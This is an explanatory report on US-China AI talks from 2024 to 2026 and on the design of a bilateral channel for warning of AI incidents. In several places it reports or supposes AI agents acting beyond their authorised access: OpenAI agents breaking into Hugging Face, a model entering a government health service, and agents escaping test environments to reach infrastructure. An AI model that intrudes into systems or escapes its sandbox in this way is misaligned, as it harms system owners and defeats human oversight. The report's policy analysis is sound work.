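Judging by official statements, China appeared keener than the United States to continue the talks. Its Foreign Ministry had called Geneva the "first meeting" of a dialogue, which implies others. When Sullivan visited Wang Yi outside Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024, the two agreed to hold another round "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). The White House's *Readout of National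 Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) reports only that they discussed "progress and next steps" on AI safety and risk, among other subjects.

This fits poorly with the American view that China did not care about the talks. Beijing would have risked little by holding a second meeting, though, and would have had another chance to protest about chips. The White House may also have seen no point in announcing a meeting without a date.

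There was little time for more talks in any case. The two governments had taken six months to follow the Woodside summit with talks in Geneva, and the August visit came only ten weeks before the US presidential election. Trump had already won when Biden and Xi met in Lima in November. The two leaders reviewed the work on AI risks and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they left any further round to the next administration.

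The two delegations were also badly matched. According to Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), the United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. In an August 2024 commentary for Project Syndicate, Karman Lucero wrote that Washington's general approach to AI talks focused on concrete risks that the government can manage or regulate directly. He cited as an example the technology policy background of Chhabra and Center, who led the American delegation.

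Singer's contrast is a little too simple, because China's main AI regulators sent people to the talks. Nobody has published a full list of participants, so outsiders cannot tell whether the CAC sent an engineer or somebody from its international office. But the Chinese side was led by a diplomat whose department handles all of China's relations with the US, in which chips were a much bigger issue than loss of control of AI.

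American export controls on chips made a deal unlikely, whoever attended the talks. One possible bargain was "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease the controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. The American side rejected this in 2024, and Singer thinks it should do so again. Without it, American negotiators had little to offer that China wanted. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Their suspicion is easy to understand, since the United States was already restricting China's access to chips when it asked China to discuss limits on advanced AI.

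Former American officials disagree about whether Chinese leaders really thought the risks were remote. Sullivan believes they did. He says they were less "AGI-pilled" than the Americans, meaning less convinced that AI able to do any intellectual task was coming soon. They expected AI to spread through factories and services, he says, so a system escaping human control seemed an abstract worry.

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and also went to Geneva, doubts that China was either uninterested in such systems or ignorant of their dangers. Remler argues that it fell behind because it lacked computing power, not because it chose another path.

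If Sullivan is right, stronger evidence of danger should change Chinese minds in later talks. But Remler's account implies that the indifference was at least partly a bargaining position, which Beijing could keep up for as long as it seemed useful. The Los Angeles Times described a similar pattern in earlier negotiations, in which China won easier terms by pleading that it was behind.

The American election then ended the talks. A week after the Geneva meeting, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned that a Trump administration might suspend them. During the transition, Sullivan urged the incoming team to continue the talks. He found the team far more laissez-faire about AI, and its members did not seem particularly interested.

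### AI at the Busan meeting

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, for the first time in Trump's second term. They talked mostly about trade, including tariffs, fentanyl and China's new export controls on rare earths, the metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. According to the Chinese account, Xi said there were good prospects for cooperation in several fields, including AI, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. Trump told reporters afterwards that they had discussed chips, but not Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line at the time.

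Neither government announced new AI talks. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote in *Foreign Policy* in September 2026 that the two countries had held no formal AI dialogue for two years, while accidents involving frontier systems became more common. By then the two presidents had agreed to resume talks. The Los Angeles Times attributed the agreement to alarm in both governments over Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability that appeared in April.

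### How former officials judge Geneva

Center gave the harshest verdict of those who took part. In an interview with the American public broadcaster NPR, published by WVIA as *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he called the Chinese officials professional and courteous. But he said that the United States took the presidents' mandate seriously, while China "decided to play for geopolitical advantage".

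Center speaks for the American side, which had announced before the meeting that it would not negotiate on China's main concern. Among other advice for the new talks, he advised not losing sight of the need for the United States to "lead in all facets of AI". That is a reasonable goal for an American official, but Chinese diplomats suspected that roughly this goal lay behind the American proposals.

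Sullivan judged the Geneva meeting more favorably. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026), he conceded that it produced no significant results but called it an important step, because it was the first of its kind and both sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. Neither readout lists those areas, so this is hard to check. His account can be true alongside the attendees' complaints, since seven hours leaves time to name some risks and still spend much of the day on chips.

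An outside assessment was closer to Center's. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, called the outcomes of the talks modest and the nuclear statement at Lima the most significant advance. Sullivan wrote that the Lima statement took more than a year to negotiate, so work on it must have begun well before the Geneva meeting, which deserves only part of the credit.

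Some former officials think such meetings are worth holding even if they produce no agreement. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010 and did not take part in the Geneva talks, made this case for the renewed dialogue in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. She argued that talking lets Washington see where Chinese AI is going and where it succeeds or fails, and asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

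Chinese officials can read that too, and if Americans value the talks as a way to find weaknesses, Beijing has a good reason to send diplomats who know little about the technology and keep its engineers at home. The mismatch in expertise in Geneva may have been partly deliberate, though no Chinese participant has said so publicly.

In Geneva, the Americans at least learned that China would not discuss safety apart from chips, and the Chinese heard directly that the US would not trade away the controls. By 2026, several of the critics had concluded that the next talks should cover less. Singer proposed starting with how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. Under his proposal, both sides would withhold specialist knowledge in fields such as biology and the prompts they use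 to extract sensitive data.

Center also favours cooperation in small areas where both countries face the same security threat, with a way to test and verify whatever China promises. He sees some grounds for this because more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously, China's leaders speak about them a little more openly, and Chinese developers have capable models of their own, which gives Beijing more confidence. But he also suspects that Beijing may take advantage of the American debate about slowing down, leaving the United States to deal with the dangers while Chinese companies sell their models around the world.

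## What did the two governments agree in 2026?

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a dialogue on AI, set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, and hold the next round of talks in November. Both governments published all three promises. Neither promised to test a model, limit what it can do or delay its release. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, but the written agreements on AI date from the September visit.

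### Beijing, 13–15 May

Before Trump's trip, scholars in Shanghai hoped for more than a promise to talk. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) called AI a major focus of the summit and asked whether the presidents could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation on risk. The presidents agreed only to talk, and at first only verbally.

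The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), on 17 May. It lists Chinese purchases of 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of farm products a year, promises on rare earths, and shared positions on Iran and North Korea, but does not mention AI.

Bessent spoke publicly about the AI talks, and Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed them on 19 May, The Standard reported. Guo was answering a question about press reports that the presidents had discussed AI regulation, according to Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*. In the answer Xinhua published, he gave no date or subjects for the talks, did not name who would lead them, and did not mention risk. He spoke of promoting AI development and improving its governance, while the South China Morning Post (2026) attributed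 the agreement to both countries' growing concern about misuse of the technology.

The same summit created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The White House fact sheet gives a purpose for each but doesn't mention the AI talks. American officials may have left them out because the two sides had agreed on little beyond the principle of holding them. Stanford University's DigiChina project asked specialists to assess the summit in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, and its editors wrote of the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

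### Preparations over the summer

Reuters reported on 21 July that officials were planning an AI dialogue. Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to lead the agenda when Xi came to Washington.

Chinese state media and commentators said the Americans wanted talks because they feared losing the AI race. They cited the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. But Trump and Xi had agreed to talk two months before the conference, so the partnerships are weak evidence for this claim. The alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model in April fits the timing better.

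Chinese officials said little before the talks. On 24 July, after Trump said the two leaders would discuss AI, the spokesperson Lin Jian told a journalist that China was willing to carry out what the presidents had agreed. On 7 September another journalist asked whether AI talks would take place within weeks and what China hoped to gain. The spokesperson Mao Ning answered only that the two sides were in communication about AI. The talks began 13 days later.

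### New York, 20 September

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met on a Sunday at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters, joined by US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Chinese trade official Li Chenggang. The meeting lasted about eight hours and included a private conversation between Bessent and He. Bessent then told reporters that the United States had proposed a way for each government to notify the other of incidents such as security threats. According to Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, Bessent said the forum would be called the "US-China AI dialogue".

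The Chinese readout had one sentence on AI. Xinhua's text, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), ends by saying that the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". It does not mention a notification system.

Bessent gave more detail on CNBC the next day. The two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an "incident line" and would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Bessent wanted them to start discussing protocols so that they could agree on the leading dangers, which means they had not yet agreed on these. Possible subjects for the dialogue included the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

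Bessent also said in the CNBC interview that AI companies were responsible for preventing accidents. He said OpenAI's managers had to answer for their agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and that the laboratories "can slow down anytime they want to". On this view, the governments' role is to warn each other when something goes wrong.

On 24 September a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson, He Yadong, called the New York talks the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They were the first only under that mechanism, because the two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva in 2024. Press reports have numbered the meetings differently. Yeni Şafak, for example, described the session planned for November as the inaugural one, although both governments called it the "next" one.

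Officials spent seven hours discussing only AI in Geneva, whereas in New York they also had tariffs, rare earths and the trade truce to discuss. The consultations continued in New York and Washington until 23 September. Neither government's account includes the time spent on AI.

### Why AI became part of the trade talks

On 28 September, the Chinese Commerce Ministry said that Bessent and He Lifeng would establish the AI Dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, in their existing roles as heads of the trade talks, Global Times reported. The ministry listed the AI agreement among the results of that round of talks.

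The White House presents the AI talks as security policy. Its September fact sheet puts the AI clauses under a heading about making the world safer for Americans, together with Iran, North Korea and arms control. The Board of Trade and the Board of Investment are under a separate heading. However, the US Treasury runs the talks, and China's commerce ministry presents them as trade policy.

The trade track gives the AI Dialogue more senior leaders than the Geneva talks had. A vice premier and a cabinet secretary can settle more on the spot than a department head or an envoy, and these two meet often. Neither is a specialist in AI, so the results will depend heavily on the people they bring.

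The arrangement also ties the AI talks to the state of trade relations. On 23 September the two sides extended their one-year trade truce, due to expire on 10 November, by two months. If the truce collapsed and the trade teams stopped meeting, the AI Dialogue would have to move to another channel or stop too. Trade officials may also be tempted to bargain over AI and other subjects together. Xi came to Washington wanting looser controls on advanced chips, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). Trade negotiators routinely discuss chips, so a Chinese delegation could easily raise them in the AI talks, as one did in Geneva.

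An American administration can still refuse to negotiate on the controls, as the current one did in November when it tightened them. But choosing the trade track makes it harder to keep AI risk separate from the commercial dispute.

### The two September lists, clause by clause

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the evening of 25 September. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's list followed on 26 September, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) summarised its AI clauses. The American wording below comes from *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a reprint of the fact sheet's main points by Tulsa Today, a local news site in Oklahoma. The Straits Times quoted the Chinese wording.

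| Clause | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | In November 2026 |
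| Incident channel | "A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such clause |

The clauses match so closely that officials probably agreed on the wording in advance. After Geneva, by contrast, the two governments' accounts had little in common. The purpose clause looks like a compromise, since "risks and benefits" covers what each side emphasized in 2024.

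The dates differ slightly. "By November" could mean before the month began if read strictly, but China's Commerce Ministry wrote "before the end of November", and Bessent had already spoken of a meeting in about two months. No one seems to have treated the difference as a dispute.

On 24 September Xi told Trump at the White House that AI must always be under human control. Neither government's AI clauses mention human control, testing, guardrails or export controls, or name the agencies that will take part. Ben Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

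According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. That judgment is reasonable for AI, because the governments now had a name for the talks, a month for the next meeting and a stated purpose, which they had lacked in May.

### "Super intelligence" and "AI"

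The American name for the forum was new. On 20 September Bessent was still calling it the "US-China AI dialogue". Four days later Trump welcomed Xi by saying they would discuss "security, technology and super intelligence", Financial Express' *US-China talks* reported. The next evening the White House wrote that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence".

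Trump's own account was weaker. He wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, not that Xi had agreed to use it. Mint reported that China had neither confirmed nor denied this. China's Foreign Ministry respected the American wording but suggested that all parties discuss the matter further and "seek consensus", which implies there was none yet. Two days later, the Commerce Ministry used the term "AI" rather than the new name.

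The difference in names has little practical effect at present, because American officials use "super intelligence" for all AI. But the White House fact sheet defines the term only as describing "the applicable emerging technologies". A later administration that gave the term its narrower technical meaning could argue that the United States had promised to report very few incidents, while the Chinese clause would still cover ordinary AI. This dispute may never arise, but an agreed definition would remove the doubt, and the September texts do not contain one.

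### What each side said about limits on AI

On the morning of the White House talks, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this "is China's position also." The post is hard to reconcile with the new rules that Chinese ministries had issued that spring. It is more accurate if read as a claim that neither government wants to halt AI development, since Beijing has shown no interest in a general slowdown.

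Chinese President Xi's remarks that day had a different emphasis. He said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to develop and manage AI for good. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, noted that Chinese statements on cooperation with the United States usually refer to strengthening cooperation or dialogue, whereas Xi paired developing AI well with controlling it well, Lianhe Zaobao reported. The account took "controlling it well" to refer to the risks of misuse and loss of control.

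On 26 September, the day the Chinese list came out, Trump said that the United States wanted to keep its technological advantage and did not want to "integrate" its AI development with China's, though neither list would have required integration.

At the Foreign Ministry's briefing on 28 September, a foreign journalist suggested that the new mechanism seemed closer to the American approach to AI than to the Chinese one. The journalist said China had long wanted a broad approach involving many countries, including ethical guidelines and human control, while the United States wanted a narrow one focused on safety and on warnings between particular parties.

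The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, did not answer this directly. He repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and added that China was also willing to keep in touch through the dialogue with Washington. The journalist had a point, because the September clauses mention neither the UN nor global governance. But China gave up nothing by accepting them, since it can still promote its plans at the UN while it talks to the Americans about incidents.

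### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent said in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a week before Trump's trip to Shenzhen, that the presidents' meeting there would advance the new dialogue. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to a Reuters report in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

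Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. The September lists do not include testing. In an exchange of best practices, each side normally explains its methods. Neither government would have to show the other its results, accept the other's tests or hold back a model that failed.

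Even so, the two governments have quite different testing methods to compare. American officials could learn from China's content tests how to make testing routine for more than a thousand services, and Chinese officials could learn from CAISI how to test for dangerous abilities.

A good test of dangerous abilities can be dangerous to share. Questions that show whether a model can help build a biological weapon also point to which knowledge matters for building one, and an attack used to test a model's defences also works for somebody who wants to misuse the model. The two sides could still compare how they choose testers, when they test and what they do after a bad result, which would fit Singer's proposal for the new talks.

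Only the American side has announced this subject, so it is Washington's expectation for the talks, and China may want to discuss something else. Bessent warned the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries and said their interests would not always coincide.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that Trump was more willing to approve such talks because he was confident that the United States was ahead. Chan thought a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. If he is right about Trump's reason, American support for the talks could weaken as the gap between the two countries' models narrows, even though they would then have more to learn from each other.

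### Shenzhen, 19 November

The presidents met for about an hour during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese account in Global Times (2026), Xi called on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination against the risks of AI and to ensure that it always remains under human control. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump's opening remarks were about Iran, energy shipments, trade and American farmers.

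Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The Shenzhen meeting did not visibly advance the incident channel. In September both governments had written that they agreed to establish it. Afterwards, The Straits Times described an agreement "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism whose scope and operation remained unclear. The newspaper may have been cautious, but two months after the promise nobody had published details that would justify stronger wording.

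Relations over technology had worsened that week. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. The Chinese readout of the presidents' meeting did not mention the chip dispute. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, found this unsurprising because Beijing wanted to stress the general direction of relations. The omission also allowed Xi to ask for cooperation on AI risk without publicly making it conditional on chips.

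Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails on AI, and on 19 November he told the APEC leaders that he opposed robust regulation of it. Neither position contradicts the AI Dialogue, because neither an exchange of views nor a line for warnings binds companies. But these positions limit what the American negotiators can offer. If the two sides compared their tests and found that both should require a test before release, Bessent would have to persuade a president who had publicly rejected such rules.

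Treasury Secretary Bessent, who heads the American side in the AI talks, also made competitive remarks after the trip. A day after the presidents discussed shared risks, he described Chinese AI as one of them. Reuters reported him saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which people were reportedly using in cyberattacks. Chinese officials presumably noticed, though Beijing says much the same about American export controls.

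Sun Chenghao, a senior fellow at Tsinghua University, suggested judging the meetings by whether the leaders' agreements became working arrangements. Sun told The Straits Times that frequent summits are valuable when they build institutions that can handle disputes without the presidents. The November session of the dialogue was the first chance to show this on AI.

### Did the November session take place?

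It is not publicly known whether the session took place, who attended or what they discussed. UDN reported that the two governments had set it for 27 November and that their teams had discussed the agenda, participants and topics in several rounds, online and in person. UDN did not name an official as the source for the date. By 5 December no readout or news report of the session had appeared in English or Chinese.

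Such silence is unusual between the two governments. The Board of Trade's farm working group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's Commerce Ministry announced the meeting the next day (News, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026). After the New York talks in September, both sides mentioned AI within a day. The sensitivity of the subject doesn't explain the silence very well, because even the two militaries' working groups met publicly that month, in Washington and Shanghai.

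The officials may have postponed the session. The new chip restrictions and Beijing's threat to retaliate would be an obvious reason, although no one has publicly linked them to the AI talks. The session may also have taken place quietly, or both governments may count conversations in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Bessent said in September that the next meeting would be there. The lack of an announcement makes a postponement somewhat more likely than a secret meeting, but it is weak evidence.

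If the session did not take place in November, the two governments missed the only deadline in the AI clauses of their September lists. A few weeks' delay would matter little, but the talks could lapse, as the 2024 talks did before a second round. A missed date is less likely to end the talks this time because the teams have other business that brings them together.

### Miami, 14–15 December

Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. On 3 December The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that the meeting was days away and would be a record fourth between them in one year. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, had told a Washington audience that the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China and was still open to some kind of deal.

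After the September visit, Beijing revealed that the two countries' armed forces were working on a memorandum to prevent accidents. In November the text was still unfinished, and progress had been slow because American officials disagreed among themselves. The details of the AI incident channel, which dates from the same visit, may also take time to settle. AI is a newer subject, and the two governments have much less experience of working together on it.

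Trade may take up much of the time in Miami. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, 26 days after the summit ends. Extending it would keep the trade teams meeting, along with the officials responsible for the AI Dialogue.

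## How would a channel for AI incidents work?

The two governments have promised a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, but they have not explained how it would work. Experts have mostly proposed an office in each capital that would send the other short, factual messages when an AI system causes trouble across the border. In November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not settle who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after a warning. As of early December, neither government had announced whether the channel was running, according to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*.

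The channel's main purpose would be to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) warned in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack as AI systems become more autonomous. The worry became more concrete in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted by The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche asked what would happen if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not under attack.

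### What the older hotlines teach

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his messages home by commercial telegraph. He later recalled praying that the runner would take them straight to the Western Union office (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). Washington and Moscow set up a direct line the next year. Washington used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

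The closer model for AI is a pair of nuclear risk reduction centres that Washington and Moscow agreed to open in 1987. The centres handle routine business, whereas the hotline connected leaders in a crisis. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes them as a secure, round-the-clock link for notices that arms control agreements require. Al-Sayed thinks a short standard form would be useful for AI too, because governments would have to work out the technical and organisational questions before they could fill it in.

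In 2013 the centres' work expanded to cover computer network crises. On 31 October 2016 President Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about Russian interference in the American election, so governments have used the older lines to make accusations as well as to reassure each other.

Treaties gave the staff of those centres routine messages to send. An AI channel would have none unless the governments created them, and its staff might meet their counterparts for the first time in an emergency. Elmgren and Koh therefore recommended regular exchanges when nothing is wrong. They wrote their proposal, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, after the Beijing summit in May. Both work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank.

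The United States and China already have two lines of their own, a hotline between the capitals set up in 1998 and a defence telephone link set up in 2008, but the lines have a poor record. Elmgren and Koh write that American calls on the hotline went unanswered after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take American calls on the defence line when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory.

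The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University as saying that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. Junior officers have little power to act on their own. The problem was this delay, not the equipment, so a better telephone would make almost no difference. The AI channel needs a duty officer in Beijing who is allowed to confirm that a message has arrived, and perhaps ask a technical question, without waiting for the leadership's decision.

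Hotlines have also had some successes. In 2020, American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley, the top US officer, reportedly used the defence line to reassure his counterpart. Ruhl cautions that most crisis communication is secret, which makes it hard to judge how well hotlines work. The public may well never hear about successful calls.

### Which incidents would count?

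Experts disagree about how serious an incident must be to belong in the channel, and whether the channel should cover deliberate attacks. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, and the Brookings Institution fellows Kyle Chan and Melanie Sisson gave their views to VOA. The table compares these views with Elmgren and Koh's definition.

| Proposal | What the channel would cover | Accident or attack? |
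|---|---|---|
| Triolo | An autonomous agent gets into websites or other online systems in either country without permission | Agents acting by themselves |
| Chan | Serious physical or economic harm, such as the shutdown of a hospital | Mainly accidents, to judge by the example |
| Sisson | Accidents and unexpected behaviour in AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI | Both, as separate categories |
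| Elmgren and Koh | A sudden event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | Accidents, theft and misuse by non-state groups; no clear attacks by a state |

Triolo's trigger would produce many more warnings than Chan's. An agent that strays into someone else's system may only have read a few files, and an office that receives such notices every week could stop taking them seriously. But if the governments wait for serious harm, the warning arrives only after, for example, a hospital has closed. Elmgren and Koh's wording falls between the two because it covers events that endanger people, even if nobody has been hurt yet. It leaves out slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually declines.

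The disagreement over attacks is harder to settle, because the two sides usually don't know on the first day whether an incident was intentional. If the channel covered only accidents, officials would have to decide whether an incident was one before calling, even though the call is supposed to help them find out. Elmgren and Koh partly avoid this problem by excluding only clearly adversarial incidents that somebody has traced to a state, so unclear cases are still covered.

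Sisson's second category makes more sense for attacks by criminals or terrorists, who might use a model from one country against targets in the other. A government that ordered an attack is unlikely to give notice of it, but the victim could use the channel to ask about an attack it suspects was deliberate. If an incident touched nuclear command systems or similarly important infrastructure, Sisson would want both leaders to be told quickly.

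LaRoche is concerned that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice and no common idea of how to respond. Chan is more willing to start without them. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Chan proposed "selective sharing", in which the two sides would first share limited information about worrying incidents, including some that are already public, and share more over time.

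Chan's approach could start immediately, and it would give the offices the routine communication they lack. LaRoche's point matters more once an emergency begins. If the governments have never agreed on a threshold, one that hears nothing for a week cannot tell whether nothing happened or the other side thought an event too small to mention.

### Who would answer, and how fast?

The trade teams are responsible for the AI Dialogue, but they are unlikely to be the right people to read an AI agent's logs at short notice. Triolo expects this work to need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

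Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, because it already runs the US nuclear risk reduction centre. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would provide technical help. In China they would pair the Foreign Ministry with the CAC, or let the CAC lead so that messages reach technical experts at once. They prefer civilian agencies because political shocks tend to disrupt military contacts first. Beijing, for example, cancelled several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022.

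Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University has proposed a separate military hotline for AI incidents. Jiang fears that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country would mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anybody understood what had happened. The hotline could exist alongside a civilian office because the two would deal with different dangers. The office would suit an accident at a commercial laboratory, while the hotline would let military officers speak directly to each other about concerns such as a drone.

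Deciding who staffs each end of the channel will be contentious. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies or groups of bodies with some part in governing frontier AI, among them the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and the Treasury. None is clearly responsible for working with other countries to reduce risk. Responsibility in China is similarly divided among ministries, police and security services.

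Bessent has said that either side should be able to notify the other swiftly, but not how quickly. Jiang and Sisson, who took part in an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and security, think a government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. No laboratory can establish what its agent did in that time, so the first message would have to go out before the facts are known and be corrected later. The existing defence line would be too slow, because a call requires 48 hours' notice.

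### What would a warning contain?

Elmgren and Koh would limit messages to technical facts, excluding intelligence, claims about who was responsible for an attack, and general disputes over AI policy. For the form, they point to existing ways of classifying AI incidents, such as the reporting framework of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

A useful first message could fit on one page. It would give the time of the incident, the kind of system involved, the networks it may have reached, and whether it was still running. It should also separate what the sender has confirmed from what it only suspects. As Jiang suggests, the sender could also state that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

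The receiver would need some of these details to protect its own networks, but the sender would hesitate to share them. An account of how an agent got out of its test environment also reveals a weakness in the laboratory, and a list of the systems it entered shows the receiver's hackers what the model can do. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in times of tension, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

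The governments have published no limits on what the receiver may do with a warning. It could pass the technical details to its power companies, as the sender intends. It could also leak the message to embarrass the sender, or cite it as a reason to ban the laboratory's products. After one such episode, the sender's lawyers would advise against sending more warnings. A sensible minimum would be a promise to use warnings only for protection and investigation, and to consult the sender before publishing them.

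The promise would be hard to enforce. War on the Rocks describes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, and notes that it includes no means of verification. Such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that a European agreement called for.

Regular meetings would let the United States and China complain about misuse and correct mistakes. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend modelling them on the two militaries' talks on encounters at sea. Officials would use the meetings to agree on definitions and notification procedures, and to review each incident afterwards. The plan also includes industry representatives, who have no announced role in the official arrangements.

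### Why companies have to report first

The nuclear model does not fit AI incidents well because governments would often depend on companies for the information. Moscow and Washington used the risk reduction centres to report their own actions, but frontier models belong to companies, as Al-Sayed points out. Some recent intrusions came to light only because a company reported itself. OpenAI, for example, said that a model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026.

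Triolo would first have each country require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, because a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. Only then would the two governments agree on a threshold for telling each other. Lee and Hedlin make the same argument in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. No federal law or regulation in the United States specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. A White House body called the Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator.

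Officials must also be able to check what a company tells them. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre at US$15 million, compared with almost US$90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute.

They see nearly the opposite problem in China, where the state has ample power over companies but spreads it across many bodies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the best specialists work at private research institutes that cannot demand a company's internal records. China's rules on reporting network incidents may not apply to the laboratory whose AI agent caused the incident.

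Al-Sayed also objects to the whole idea of a channel between states because it can obscure the developer's responsibility. If the two governments settle an incident privately, the company that caused it may never have to explain itself. This warning about secrecy is fair, but it supports requiring company reports rather than doing without the channel.

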